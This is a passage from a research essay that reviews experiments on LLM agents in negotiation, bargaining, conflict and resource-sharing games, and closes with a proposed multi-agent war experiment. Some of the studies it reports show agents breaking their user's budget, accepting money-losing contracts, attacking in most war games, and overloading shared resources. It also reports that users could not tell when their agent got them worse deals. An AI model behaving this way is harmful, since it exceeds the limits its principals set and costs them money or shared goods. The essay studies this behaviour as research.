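Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran all four with GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of around 80 units or around 40. The two bargain for up to ten rounds over a quantity and a total payment, and get nothing if they don't agree. Each pairing negotiated 240 times, with these average profits:

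| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Joint profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $655 | $777 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $824 | $680 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $562 | $931 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $607 | $926 | $1,534 |

A buyer that upgrades alone gains $169 and costs the seller $97. A seller that upgrades alone gains $154 and costs the buyer $93. If both upgrade, their joint profit rises by $102, but the seller gains $150 and the buyer loses $48.

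Each side earns more with GPT-5.2 whichever model the other side uses, so if the better model costs nothing extra, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to upgrade. The buyer then earns less than if neither had upgraded. This loss may be due to chance, since profits vary a lot from deal to deal, but the incentive to upgrade is clear enough. Much of the gain from a better model comes at the other side's expense, and a buyer facing an upgraded seller upgrades mainly to reduce its own loss.

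In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real cars, houses and electronic devices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. To measure how much money a user loses by having a weak agent, they used only negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline, then replaced one copy with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 percent less. This estimate leaves out negotiations between two weak agents, so it doesn't show what happens when both sides improve.

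Negotiating over price alone is a constant-sum game, so better models on both sides can raise the total gain only by avoiding failed or forbidden deals. That can still matter, since the smallest Qwen model in the main comparison broke its user's budget in 11.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. There was no all-Haiku market, so the effect of upgrading everyone is unknown.

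The people who got worse deals didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Several of the coalition models assume that agents know who is strongest and can therefore combine against them, but people who can't tell that they are losing have no reason to combine against anyone.

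### How much a better model is worth

A model's general capability does not predict its bargaining power well when the rivals come from different companies. Liang and Xu also paired the flagship models of three companies. Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, kept only 34 percent of the profit when it sold to GPT-5.2, and 21 percent when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro. In Ríos, Manrique and colleagues' *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller of six models but did badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks, but their bargaining results were far apart.

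How much a lead in capability matters also depends on the type of game. *SocialGym* (2026) rates ten models with Elo, the chess rating system. Elo converts the difference between two ratings into an expected result using the same logistic curve as Hirshleifer's difference form. In games that involve negotiation, nine of the ten models were within 27 points of one another, so the best of the nine has an expected score of only about 54 percent against the worst. In the 50 generated strategy games of *GENSTRAT* (2026), the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 1.73 chips per game larger in the third of games with the most possible positions than in the third with the fewest. A lead in capability is therefore more decisive in complicated games, and real conflicts are more complicated than any of these games.

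Bargaining power can also come from an agent's situation. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose for it with each round of delay. The side that loses less can hold out longer. When GPT-5.2 bargained with GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 to 67 percent depending on which side lost less from delay. Swapping the models' roles changed the share by only 17 percentage points.

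Even so, the agents used this advantage less than theory predicts. Across nine models that each played against themselves, much less patient buyers got 40 percent of the profit instead of the predicted 13 percent, and much more patient buyers got 71 percent instead of 91 percent. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) were worse at using an advantage. They mostly ignored changes in their prompts to their alternatives to a deal and the time pressure on them. Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices. When the two sides were equally strong or equally weak, prices ended up at one edge of the acceptable range instead of near the middle.

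### When every side gets a better model

Liang and Xu's nine models came in three tiers of capability. Comparing games between copies of the same model shows what changes when both sides improve together:

| Tier | Share of possible profit achieved | Share left after the cost of delay | Deals that lost money for one side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
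| Flagship | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |

Better models found better contracts and stopped agreeing to ruinous ones. They also held out longer before agreeing, and the losses the prompts set for each round of delay wiped out everything they had gained. Those loss rates are artificial, since a round takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test. If delay causes little loss, the two sides together gain from using better models.

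Equally capable agents didn't get equal shares either. The buyer got 38 percent of the profit when GPT-5.2 bargained with itself and 91 percent when Qwen3-Max did.

In games about conflict and cooperation, giving every player a better model often led to more conflict or less cooperation. In Chupilkin's experiments, two copies of GPT-5 fought in 19 of 20 games, while two copies of GPT-5 Mini fought in 15. With public messages, the figures were 18 and 6. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less when individual and common interests conflict.

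*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) removed that conflict by letting agents help others at no loss to themselves. Groups of ten copies of OpenAI's o3-mini completed half as many tasks as they would have with perfect play, and groups of the more capable o3 completed only 17 percent as many. But capability and performance were almost unrelated across all eight models in the experiment (a correlation of 0.16), so the OpenAI pair is an exception and doesn't establish that more capable models generally do worse.

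Whether improving all the agents in a group helps them may depend on how scarce the resource they share is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once, such as a charging station. The most advanced groups, whose agents ran on different models and learned from experience, almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about 60 percent of their members. When it could serve fewer than half, they overloaded it more often than identical agents that acted at random. When it could serve only one agent, the most sophisticated group overloaded it 91.5 percent of the time, even though some of its members won 84 percent of their rounds.

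This is a simple absolute effect. The agents' relative abilities stay the same, and the outcome depends on whether the resource grows with the population. But the comparison favours the random agents, because Johnson set them to seek access at exactly the rate the resource could support, while the others didn't know its capacity. The language models were also tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and "sophistication" meant adding variety and learning to the group rather than using a stronger model. Johnson does cite a test of the same game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which more capable models did worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language models sharing a limited resource coordinate no better than people or simple rules.

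### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares upgrading one agent with upgrading all of them in a group of three or more agents that can attack each other. Liang and Xu's four pairings come closest, but each involves two agents that can only trade or walk away.

The most capable models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, are about a year old, and none of the experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The better models of 2025 had almost stopped making mistakes in arithmetic and instruction-following, such as accepting a contract at a loss, and these mistakes are unlikely to return. There is less reason to expect newer models to stop attacking first or holding out for more, since neither tendency declined consistently as models improved.

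An experiment could add numbers to Chupilkin's game. Each of ten agents would start with 10 units, an attack would use up a fixed number of them, and a contest success function would decide who wins. The researchers would run the game with a weaker model in every seat, then with a stronger model in one seat, then with the stronger model in all ten. Comparing the first run with the second would show the effect of relative capability, and comparing it with the third would show the effect of absolute capability. Repeating all three runs with a thousand times as many starting units, while an attack still uses up the same number, would test scale invariance without changing the models.

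The whole set would also have to be run with two and three agents, and attacks per agent counted as well as wars. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests need opponents that adapt, because a strategy that exploits current rivals gives them a reason to change. The agents should therefore remember earlier games. Detecting a rise in the war rate from 65 to 75 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 330 independent runs of each version, compared with Chupilkin's 20 for each model.
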